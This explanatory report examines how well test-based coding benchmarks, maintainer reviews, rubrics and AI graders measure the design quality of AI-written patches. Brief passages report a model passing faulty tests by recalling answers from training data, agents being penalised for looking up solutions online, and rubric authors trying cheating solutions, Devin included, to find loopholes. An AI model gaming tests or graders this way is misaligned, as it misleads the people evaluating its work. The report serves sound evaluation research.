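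Using AI agents as maintainers lowers the cost of testing how easily a design can be changed. Running GPT 5.5 through all 196 checkpoints of SlopCodeBench cost about $296, or $1.51 and six minutes per checkpoint. At that price and speed, a researcher could give several agents the same list of future changes, repeat each attempt to average out luck, and compare two designs within a day. The result would still depend on choosing realistic changes, and it would measure how well the design suits AI agents.

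### Whether AI and human maintainers need the same design

Some of the same properties probably make code harder to maintain for both agents and people. Large programs take more effort for both to understand. Lines of code predicted agents' costs in SlopCodeBench, and a developer on System B reported spending more time understanding the code than writing it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) sorted 465 agent-written pull requests by size and a code-quality score. Four AI reviewers then examined each one, and another AI pass made fixes. The quality score predicted how many tokens (units of text, which users pay for) this work used. If code with better scores is also easier for people to read, the same improvements would help both agents and people.

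Agents usually did better with human code in CodeThread, which suggests that they don't work best with code in their own style. Still, agents and people have different strengths. An agent can search thousands of lines in seconds and update ten copies of the same code in one go, so duplication may cause it little trouble, while a person may forget one of the copies. But people who have worked on a system for years remember why it is the way it is, whereas an agent in SlopCodeBench starts every checkpoint with only the code.

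The difference matters because people still do much of the maintenance on agent-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to such code, by every count they used. Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes.

Researchers could directly test whether people and agents struggle with the same programs by asking both to make the same changes to each one. Simula's four systems would be a good place to start, because the hours developers spent on them are already known. If agents also struggled most with System B, cheap trials with AI maintainers could replace some of the expensive human trials. If agents handled its 26,662 lines easily, choosing designs based on agent trials could favour programs that people find hard to maintain.

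## How AI code that passes tests fares with maintainers

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use tests in place of a maintainer's decision whether to merge a patch (a proposed edit to a program). Test scores would be a good guide to useful work if maintainers merged nearly all the patches that passed. When maintainers reject a patch that passed, their reasons matter, because it may be badly designed or may contain a bug the tests missed.

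### A review with the source hidden

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study directly comparing test results with maintainers' judgments. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for faulty tasks.

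The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One maintainer reviewed each patch on GitHub, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. The maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. Two of METR's choices favoured the AI patches. It told maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write any, and it deleted leftover debugging files.

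The main comparison uses the 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the patches that failed. It also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and used the results to adjust the AI scores.

| Projects | Test score minus merge rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three, before adjustment | 34.9 |
| All three, after adjustment | 24.2 |
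| scikit-learn, after adjustment | 18.3 |
| Sphinx, after adjustment | 23.3 |
| pytest, after adjustment | 43.1 |

The first two rows imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap appears in all three projects, but its size in any one project is hard to interpret. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so pytest may have higher standards than the other projects or may just have had a stricter reviewer.

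### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers rejected some patches for reasons unrelated to design. They could say that a patch didn't resolve the issue, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor. According to the news site The Decoder, "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which better tests could have caught. The "code quality" category is also broader than design, since it includes wordy code and departures from a project's style. The 24-point gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often maintainers rejected working patches for design faults than as an estimate of that rate.

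Models with similar test results can differ in code quality. Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 issues, but METR found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Merge rates can also miss real progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 60, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more. Many patches had gone from failing the tests to working but being poorly written.

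### What the 68% baseline means

Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. METR left the test scores unchanged because all the human patches pass the tests.

This calculation assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as they turned down the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Suppose instead that they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34% of a batch, the share of good patches *g* satisfies:

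0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34

This gives *g* = 0.24 / 0.58, or 41% instead of 50%. The baseline is also imprecise, because 32 acceptances out of 47 are compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

The 68% figure is an imperfect measure of how often experts agree about code. Standards change, so a maintainer may have good reason to reject a patch that was acceptable years ago. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. But other features of the study probably raised the figure. The human patches were final versions that their authors could revise after review, and a maintainer might recognise one from the project's history.

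The sample also includes only patches that projects had accepted, so it can't be used to calculate kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. A reviewer who accepted everything would have matched the original decisions perfectly. To measure agreement, METR would have needed some patches that projects had rejected, or two maintainers for each patch.

The maintainers' estimates of progress suggest that many of the patches they rejected were nearly ready to merge. On average, they thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. Since they accepted only 68%, they rejected at least 17% of the human patches despite rating them that highly. Those make up more than half of the rejected human patches. They also considered some of the rejected AI patches nearly ready. When METR counted every passing patch rated above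 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8.

### One attempt, without feedback

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents.

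There is little evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

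METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, looked at much larger changes. The human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

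| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji. Its version passed all 26 tests, but the agent wrote its own code to count characters instead of using the project's existing function, and it added redundant input checks. The pull request also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix, and that the four attempts that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks.

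These results are weaker evidence about design than the headline suggests. Missing tests and documentation were the most common problems among the passing attempts, and an agent could probably fix many of them if someone asked. Only two of the four passing attempts had other quality problems. The sample is also very small. Even if half of all test-passing attempts were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

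### Checking patches against past reviews

METR's reviewers could object to anything they disliked. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether AI patches respect requirements that reviewers had raised before. A language model extracted design suggestions from discussions of old pull requests and grouped them into "design constraints", each with conditions for when it applies. After human checks, the researchers had 1,787 constraints for 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Three language models then voted on whether each patch satisfied or violated each constraint, or whether the constraint didn't apply.

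| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Satisfied every constraint that applied | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Pro | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |

These models have very different test scores but nearly the same level of constraint violations. Whether an individual patch passes the tests is also a poor guide to whether it satisfies the constraints. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet satisfied every applicable constraint in 53% of the patches that passed and 48% of those that failed. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was at most 0.12 for all seven agents, and none of the results was statistically significant.

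The paper's claim that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfy the constraints is too harsh, because it counts a patch as unsatisfactory when no constraint applied to it. Without those patches, the share that satisfied every applicable constraint ranged from 43% to 57%, depending on the agent. The standard is also strict, because a patch fails if it violates even one constraint. An agent that meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, will meet all three only 51% of the time.

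Errors by the AI judges could also hide a relationship between tests and design. Two experts checked the judges' work on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of it. The paper reports a kappa of 0.79, which looks too high. If the experts used each of the three possible verdicts about as often as the judges did, chance agreement would be at least a third and kappa at most about 0.71.

Many of the constraints concern a program's behaviour more than how it is divided into parts. One issue in Django, a web framework, concerned duplicate database results. Developers had once merged a one-word fix, `distinct()`, but later undid it because it failed with PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the same fix, and it passed every test in the benchmark. A maintainer who remembered the history would reject it, but it would also fail a test that used PostgreSQL.

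Yu and colleagues also gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, a rough substitute for the feedback missing from METR's study. The share of patches with a violation fell only from 37% to 31% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the models except GPT-5 then passed fewer tests. It's unclear how much better people would do. The researchers noticed that some of the human patches violated constraints too, but they don't report how many, so their scores lack a human baseline like METR's 68%.

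### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

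OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for o3, and the faulty ones make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%. But models can pass faulty tests if their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

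OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Yu and colleagues used both benchmarks, so faulty tests may partly explain why they found so little connection between passing tests and good design.

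METR's result depends on this too, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's rate is much higher, largely because it chose problems that a strong model kept failing. But with only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true rate there could plausibly be as high as about 19%. At that rate, maintainers would merge patches for another 8% of issues, or 12% after adjustment, which would halve METR's gap to about 12 points.

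### Merge decisions in everyday projects

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from late 2026. FrontierCode comes closest, grading newer models by criteria that maintainers helped to write. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested recent models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that their successors also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. These results suggest that there is still a gap between benchmark scores and professional standards, but they don't show how large it is for code.

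Special studies are still needed even though projects accept or reject AI pull requests every day, because a merge often involves no independent review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by agents to make programs faster, of which projects merged 57%. In 306 cases, the person running the agent also merged its work, 209 times within an hour. Of these quick merges, 97% contain no written comment from a person.

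Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. In most cases maintainers gave no reason for the label or the rejection, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Knowing the source may also affect the decision. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged agents' changes less often than human ones when the agent's role was visible, but not when it was undisclosed. Reviewers may be harder on work they know is from an AI, or people may supervise agents more closely when they submit the work as their own. METR avoided this problem by hiding the source.

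Review standards can also shift while researchers are measuring them. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents. More permissive reviews could raise merge rates even if the code stayed the same.

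Merged code needs later fixes more often when an agent wrote it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds that a later pull request had to fix the change were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Agents and people may have worked on different tasks, but the result fits METR's finding that some patches that pass the tests don't work, and it suggests that everyday review also misses some faulty patches.

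## Turning expert judgment into written criteria and AI graders

In METR's study, maintainers had to read every patch, so testing a new model the same way means hiring them again. A maintainer could instead describe good work on a task once, in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work. An AI grader, a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, could then apply the rubric to any number of attempts.

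For example, maintainers wrote the criteria for correctness, style and design in FrontierCode, Cognition's set of coding tasks, and AI graders apply the ones that are hard to test. The scores measure design quality well only if the criteria reflect more than one person's taste and the AI graders apply them as the maintainers would.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The 150 tasks in the first version come from 36 open-source projects. An agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. It has to infer anything else the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. Lu and colleagues describe these checks:

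| Property | Check |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests run on the patched program |
| Correct behaviour in open-ended tasks | An AI system adapts the tests to the patch's own names and wording, then the tests run |
| No damage to existing code, clean build and formatting | A command has to finish without errors |
| Useful new tests | The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code |
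| Limited scope | The patch has to stay within certain files and a certain size, and sometimes an AI grader checks where the edits are |
| Code quality | An AI grader reads the patch with a written instruction, and its score has to reach a threshold |

Adapting the tests addresses a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected working solutions for using a different function name. But the AI system might adapt a test so that a real error passes. The check on the agent's own tests can also accept a useless test. In the shop program, a test that expects a text message fails on the original code, as it should, but so does a test that creates a `Texter` and checks nothing, because the class doesn't exist yet.

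Scope limits keep patches easy to review, but they can penalise good design. In Fowler's example, tidying a program before adding features saves time from the third similar feature on. An agent that tidied first would make a larger edit and might exceed the limit.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies. Suppose the shop's maintainer writes these criteria for adding text messages, with hypothetical weights:

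| Criterion | Check | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets a text with the right total | Test | Blocker | 4 |
| Emails still arrive | Test | Blocker | 2 |
| The patch leaves unrelated files alone | Scope limit | Blocker | 1 |
| The class that prices orders doesn't send messages | AI grader | Non-blocker | 2 |
| Names follow the project's style | AI grader | Non-blocker | 1 |

A patch that puts the new code in `OrderDesk` fails only the fourth criterion, so it scores 8 / 10 = 80%. If the maintainer had made that criterion a blocker, the same patch would score zero. Choosing which criteria are blockers can therefore matter more than choosing the weights, and it also determines how much a grading mistake changes the score. If an AI grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing good work on each criterion, a good patch with ten AI-graded blockers would score zero about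 40% of the time.

Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the best average score. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, if the same effort level was best throughout. The score therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

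### A criterion about the future

The `LOG_WARNING` task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 used a new warning function for only the first line of a long warning, shows how a maintainer can write a judgment about design into a rubric. It comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++, and the function also adds the prefix "warning:". In this shortened example, `<<` sends text to a stream and `std::cerr` is the error stream:

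```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is old.\n"
              << "Use --new instead.\n";

// How Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is old.\n";
std::cerr << "Use --new instead.\n";
```

Both versions print the same two lines, but the second would split the message if the project later sent its warnings to a file. Lu and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version. The criterion is a blocker, so failing it was enough to give these patches a score of zero.

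The maintainer's view has a good case behind it, because a single function for warnings lets the project change how they work in one place, and the second version undermines that. But the task asked for the function wherever the program prints "warning:" followed by a message, and the second line has no such prefix. Another maintainer might agree about the fault but leave a comment asking for the fix, which would take seconds, and then merge the patch.

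A test could check this criterion by replacing `LOG_WARNING` with a version that writes somewhere else and checking whether every line of the warning goes there. A test for the shop program could try to add up an order without supplying a mail server, which works with `Order` but not with `OrderDesk`. Tests like these are quick and repeatable, but someone has to name the future change first. A criterion such as "easy to read" doesn't specify a change, so a reader still has to judge whether the code meets it.

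### Trying to break the rubric

Lu and colleagues found rubrics harder to check than tests, because two working solutions can deserve different scores. They therefore compare solutions to the same task and see whether the better ones score higher. After recording a reason for each criterion, the maintainer who wrote the task tries to break the rubric in three ways:

1. The maintainer acts like a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat.
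2. The maintainer writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
3. The maintainer writes four solutions of different quality, aiming at scores between 0 and 100%.

In the shop program, a cheat might add a class called `Texter` that passes every message back to `OrderDesk`, which would satisfy a check that only tests whether a separate class exists. A valid alternative might send texts from a free-standing function, and a rubric that required a class would wrongly reject it.

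Because the same person wrote the rubric and the four graded solutions, the solutions test whether the rubric reproduces that person's ranking, not whether anyone else would agree with it. Solutions with widely spaced scores are also easy to rank. If scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, two solutions 33 points apart would swap places about 1% of the time, but two solutions 10 points apart would swap about 24% of the time. Patches from competing models may often be that close.

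An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and researchers solve a random sample to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere they say the 81% reduction applies only to wrong solutions that pass. Either would be a large improvement, but SWE-bench Pro is a low standard because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. When a criterion is a matter of judgment, researchers also need a second expert to tell whether a grade is wrong.

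### A stricter second version

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Version 1.1 revised the first version and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to attempts in which the agent used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

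| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Share of the earlier score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 60% |

The top score at launch was 45.5%. The table doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

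Extra blockers lower scores even if models write equally good code. If a model satisfies each blocker 90% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all of them on 48% of tasks with seven blockers and on 35% with ten (43% more blockers). For a model that satisfies each blocker 80% of the time, the pass rate would fall from 21% to 11%, a loss of about half. This may partly explain why the weaker models' scores fell further.

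The scores also cover much more than design. Version 2.0 puts new emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. A patch that misses any of the others is faulty even if its author divided the code well, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that the other 54.5% of the work was badly designed. Cognition would have to publish separate results for the design criteria to show how often design was the problem.

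In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in the originals, including one security vulnerability. Some differences may also arise because maintainers can combine several pull requests into one task or start from a new request. A maintainer who spends 40 hours on a task will also notice more than they would in an ordinary review. Even without that preparation, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. If Cognition graded the merged originals with its rubrics, readers could see how much stricter FrontierCode is than everyday practice.

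### What outsiders can't check

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers during training. This is a real danger: GPT-5.2 passed a faulty test by recalling a detail from Django's release notes. Model developers can have their models evaluated, but independent researchers can't read the rubrics or regrade the solutions. Cognition also sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as good work by an agent. Nothing in the published results suggests that this interest has skewed them, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead both versions in the table.

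The most important figure that Lu and colleagues don't report is how often a second maintainer of the same project, working independently, would choose the same blockers or give a solution the same grade. Version 2.0 keeps most of the method and adds more auditing. Reviewers at Cognition can catch unclear or unfair criteria, but they see the maintainer's reasons first, so their approval isn't an independent judgment.

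Measuring agreement would take much less time than building the tasks. The first version should have 600 graded solutions, four for each of 150 tasks. If a second maintainer spent half an hour on each solution, the total would be 300 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours for writing the tasks. Including some patches from current models would show whether maintainers also agree about solutions of similar quality.

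### Whether AI graders recognise design faults

FrontierCode relies on AI graders for the criteria closest to design. One way to test such graders is to plant faults in code and see whether a model finds them. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with code from open-source Java projects. One alteration ties a class more closely to an object by making the class create the object instead of receiving it from outside, as if `Mailer` built its own mail server.

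They asked five models to check whether a stated fault was present, to finish a partly completed analysis, or to work from the code alone. The largest open model, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, had an F-score of 0.90 on coupling when it only had to confirm or deny a fault. Its score fell to about 0.6 when it had to find the coupled classes itself, and to 0.27 when the researchers also added unrelated classes. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 0.92 to 0.23 even without the added classes.

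In the hardest setting, experienced developers and researchers scored 0.48 on coupling, and the best model scored 0.38. On cohesion, the developers and researchers scored 0.70, and the best model scored 0.42. All five models are small or inexpensive by late 2026 standards, so current models may do much better.

This pattern supports using rubrics. Asking an AI grader whether a patch is well designed is like giving it the code alone. A rubric can instead ask whether the class that prices orders also sends messages, which is more like asking the grader to confirm or deny a fault, a task these models did well. The maintainer has already done the harder part, deciding what to look for, so a grader that follows the criteria closely can still miss a fault the maintainer didn't expect.

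Real code doesn't come with known answers as planted faults do, so people have to supply them. In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) compared four models with human ratings of nine code smells in 30 Java projects. The 76 raters, whom the paper calls developers, were final-year computer science students who had attended a one-hour lecture on smells. They rated 268 examples from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). Each example received about three ratings on average and counted as a smell if its mean rating was above 3.

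The table compares the best of the four models for each smell with a program that calls everything a smell.

| Smell | Examples that students rated as smells | Best model's F-score | F-score of always answering "smell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class (holds data but does little with it) | 17 of 29 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | 20 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Intensive Coupling (a method relies heavily on one or a few other classes) | 19 of 30 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
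| Feature Envy | 16 of 29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dispersed Coupling (a method relies on many other classes) | 18 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Long Method | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Long Parameter List | 16 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery (one change forces small edits in many places) | 16 of 30 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest (a class ignores most of what it inherits) | 10 of 30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

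Souza and colleagues conclude that the models perform strongly on simple smells such as Large Class and Long Method. But even when the best model for each smell is chosen after the fact, it beats the trivial program on only three of the nine smells, ties on one and loses on five. The F-score of 0.87 on Long Method is weak evidence of skill, because students saw the smell in 25 of 30 examples. The models could still be useful, since the trivial program can't tell any two examples apart and the F-score gives no credit for recognising sound code.

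Some disagreements may not be model errors. In one example of Long Parameter List, from the library fastjson, the longest parameter list shown has four parameters. Students and the conventional tools flagged it as a smell, but none of the four models did. Whether four is too many depends on what the method is for, and many experienced developers might agree that it isn't a smell.

### Predicting what a developer prefers

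In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 AI judges could predict which of two AI outputs a developer had picked during their own work. For 30 examples in each setting, the researchers also compared the developer's choice with the majority view of other people.

| Setting | Best AI judge matched the developer | Majority of other people matched the developer |
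|---|---|---|
| Completing code as the developer types | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
| Answering coding questions in a chat | 67% | 70% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The AI figures overstate how often the judges match the developer, because they leave out pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two outputs. The human figures are imprecise, since a match on 20 of 30 examples, for instance, is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%. Still, they show that other people often can't predict a developer's choice either, so 100% is an unrealistic target for an AI judge.

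Developers choose between outputs for many reasons besides design, including whether the code works and how much they have to read. To separate these reasons, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare each pair of outputs on features such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how heavily people and AI judges weighed each feature. In chats, the judges preferred longer explanations of code, while people preferred shorter ones. In code completion, the judges gave too little weight to clarity and too much to whether the code seemed to do the right thing. The researchers suggest that clarity may depend on a team's conventions, which the judge isn't given. A FrontierCode grader gets some of that context from the maintainer's written instruction, so it may match maintainers better than these judges matched developers.

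Order strongly affected the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge on code completion, gave the same verdict in both orders for about 82% of pairs, based on what the published figures imply. Some models trained as judges were much less consistent. Asking twice with the order reversed exposes this bias but doubles the number of queries.

Other irrelevant cues also affect AI judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested AI judges on code generation, code repair and test writing. The judges were often accurate, especially on repairs, but their decisions shifted when the prompt contained small additions, such as cues about a solution's authority, its length or whether someone had refined it. An agent's description of its own patch can contain such cues, for example by calling the code a careful refactoring. FrontierCode's graders could avoid some of this bias by reading only the code.

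*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. This would be a particular problem when a model grades another from the same family. If both tend to write to `std::cerr` directly after calling `LOG_WARNING`, the grader may not flag it unless the rubric mentions it.

None of these studies compares AI graders with maintainers judging the design of whole pull requests. Saad and colleagues used planted faults, Souza and colleagues relied on students, and Mittal and colleagues used developers' choices between two outputs. How closely an AI grader with a good rubric would match an experienced maintainer is still unknown.

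### Why a perfect grader would look imperfect

The limit that noisy expert ratings place on metrics, a correlation of about 0.63 when reliability is 0.4, applies to AI graders too. It follows from treating an expert's score as real quality plus an unrelated error. If the variance of the scores is 10, quality contributes 4 and error contributes 6. A perfect grader would report the quality alone, and its correlation with the expert's scores would be:

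correlation = standard deviation of quality / standard deviation of scores = √4 / √10 = √0.4 ≈ 0.63

Averaging several experts' judgments reduces the error and raises this ceiling. The earlier formula for the reliability of an average gives a ceiling of about 0.82 with three experts, 0.88 with five and 0.95 with 14.

Two experts whose scores each have a reliability of 0.4 would correlate with each other at only 0.4. An AI grader whose scores correlate at 0.4 with one expert's is therefore about as accurate as the other expert, even though the correlation looks poor on its own, provided the grader's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors.

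Researchers can correct for the ceiling by dividing the observed correlation by it. A grader that correlates at 0.5 with one expert would correlate at about 0.5 / 0.63 = 0.79 with real quality. But the correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is. If the reliability were really 0.6, the ceiling would be 0.77 and the corrected figure 0.65. To estimate reliability, several experts have to grade the same code independently, which is another reason to want that figure for FrontierCode.

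### Matching one maintainer, matching a panel and being right

A grader can exceed the 0.63 ceiling without judging quality any better, because some of an expert's departures from the consensus reflect fairly stable personal standards that a model can learn. Suppose 40% of the variation in a maintainer's scores reflects judgments that all maintainers share, 30% reflects the maintainer's own consistent taste, and 30% is chance. The table compares two ideal graders, one that copies this maintainer's standards and one that learns only what maintainers share.

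| Grader | Correlation with this maintainer | Correlation with another maintainer | Correlation with the average of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one maintainer | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Learns the shared standard | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Anyone who tested the graders only against the first maintainer's judgments would choose the copy. That may be the right choice for a project this person runs, since they will have to maintain the code and a consistent style has some value in itself. But the shared standard is better for comparing AI systems that thousands of projects use.

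FrontierCode's verdict on each patch depends mainly on one maintainer's criteria. It can probably rank models more reliably than it can judge a single patch, because rankings average over many projects, and one maintainer's preference for short functions may cancel out another's dislike of them. But averaging can't remove a preference that most of the contributors share, and Cognition describes them as "20+" developers, so each may have shaped several of the 150 tasks.

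A grader that matched a large panel of maintainers perfectly could still be wrong. If a quarter of what the maintainers agree on were a shared mistake about what makes code easy to change, the grader would correlate with real quality at only 0.87 (the square root of 0.75). Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that agreement between human judges, AI judges and other evidence can increase confidence in a result but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid.

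Baltes and colleagues describe an earlier study of six models on ten labelling tasks in software engineering. The models agreed with people most on tasks where the models also agreed with each other, and did poorly on tasks where people often disagreed. A project could therefore run several AI graders and send the patches they disagree about to a maintainer. This approach would still miss cases where all the graders make the same mistake.

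Testing a rubric requires making later changes to the code it graded. For the `LOG_WARNING` task, the obvious test is to redirect the warnings to a file and count the extra edits each version needs. For broader criteria, researchers could give the four graded solutions to several developers or agents, ask for the same new features, and measure the time and errors. If the higher-scoring solutions took no less work, the rubric would be measuring its author's preferences rather than maintainability.

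## What happens when AI is selected or trained on a design score

A developer can use a design score to compare programs an AI system has already written, or to decide what the system will write. In the second case, the developer might generate several designs and keep the one that scores highest, or use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making outputs with a high score (the reward) more likely.

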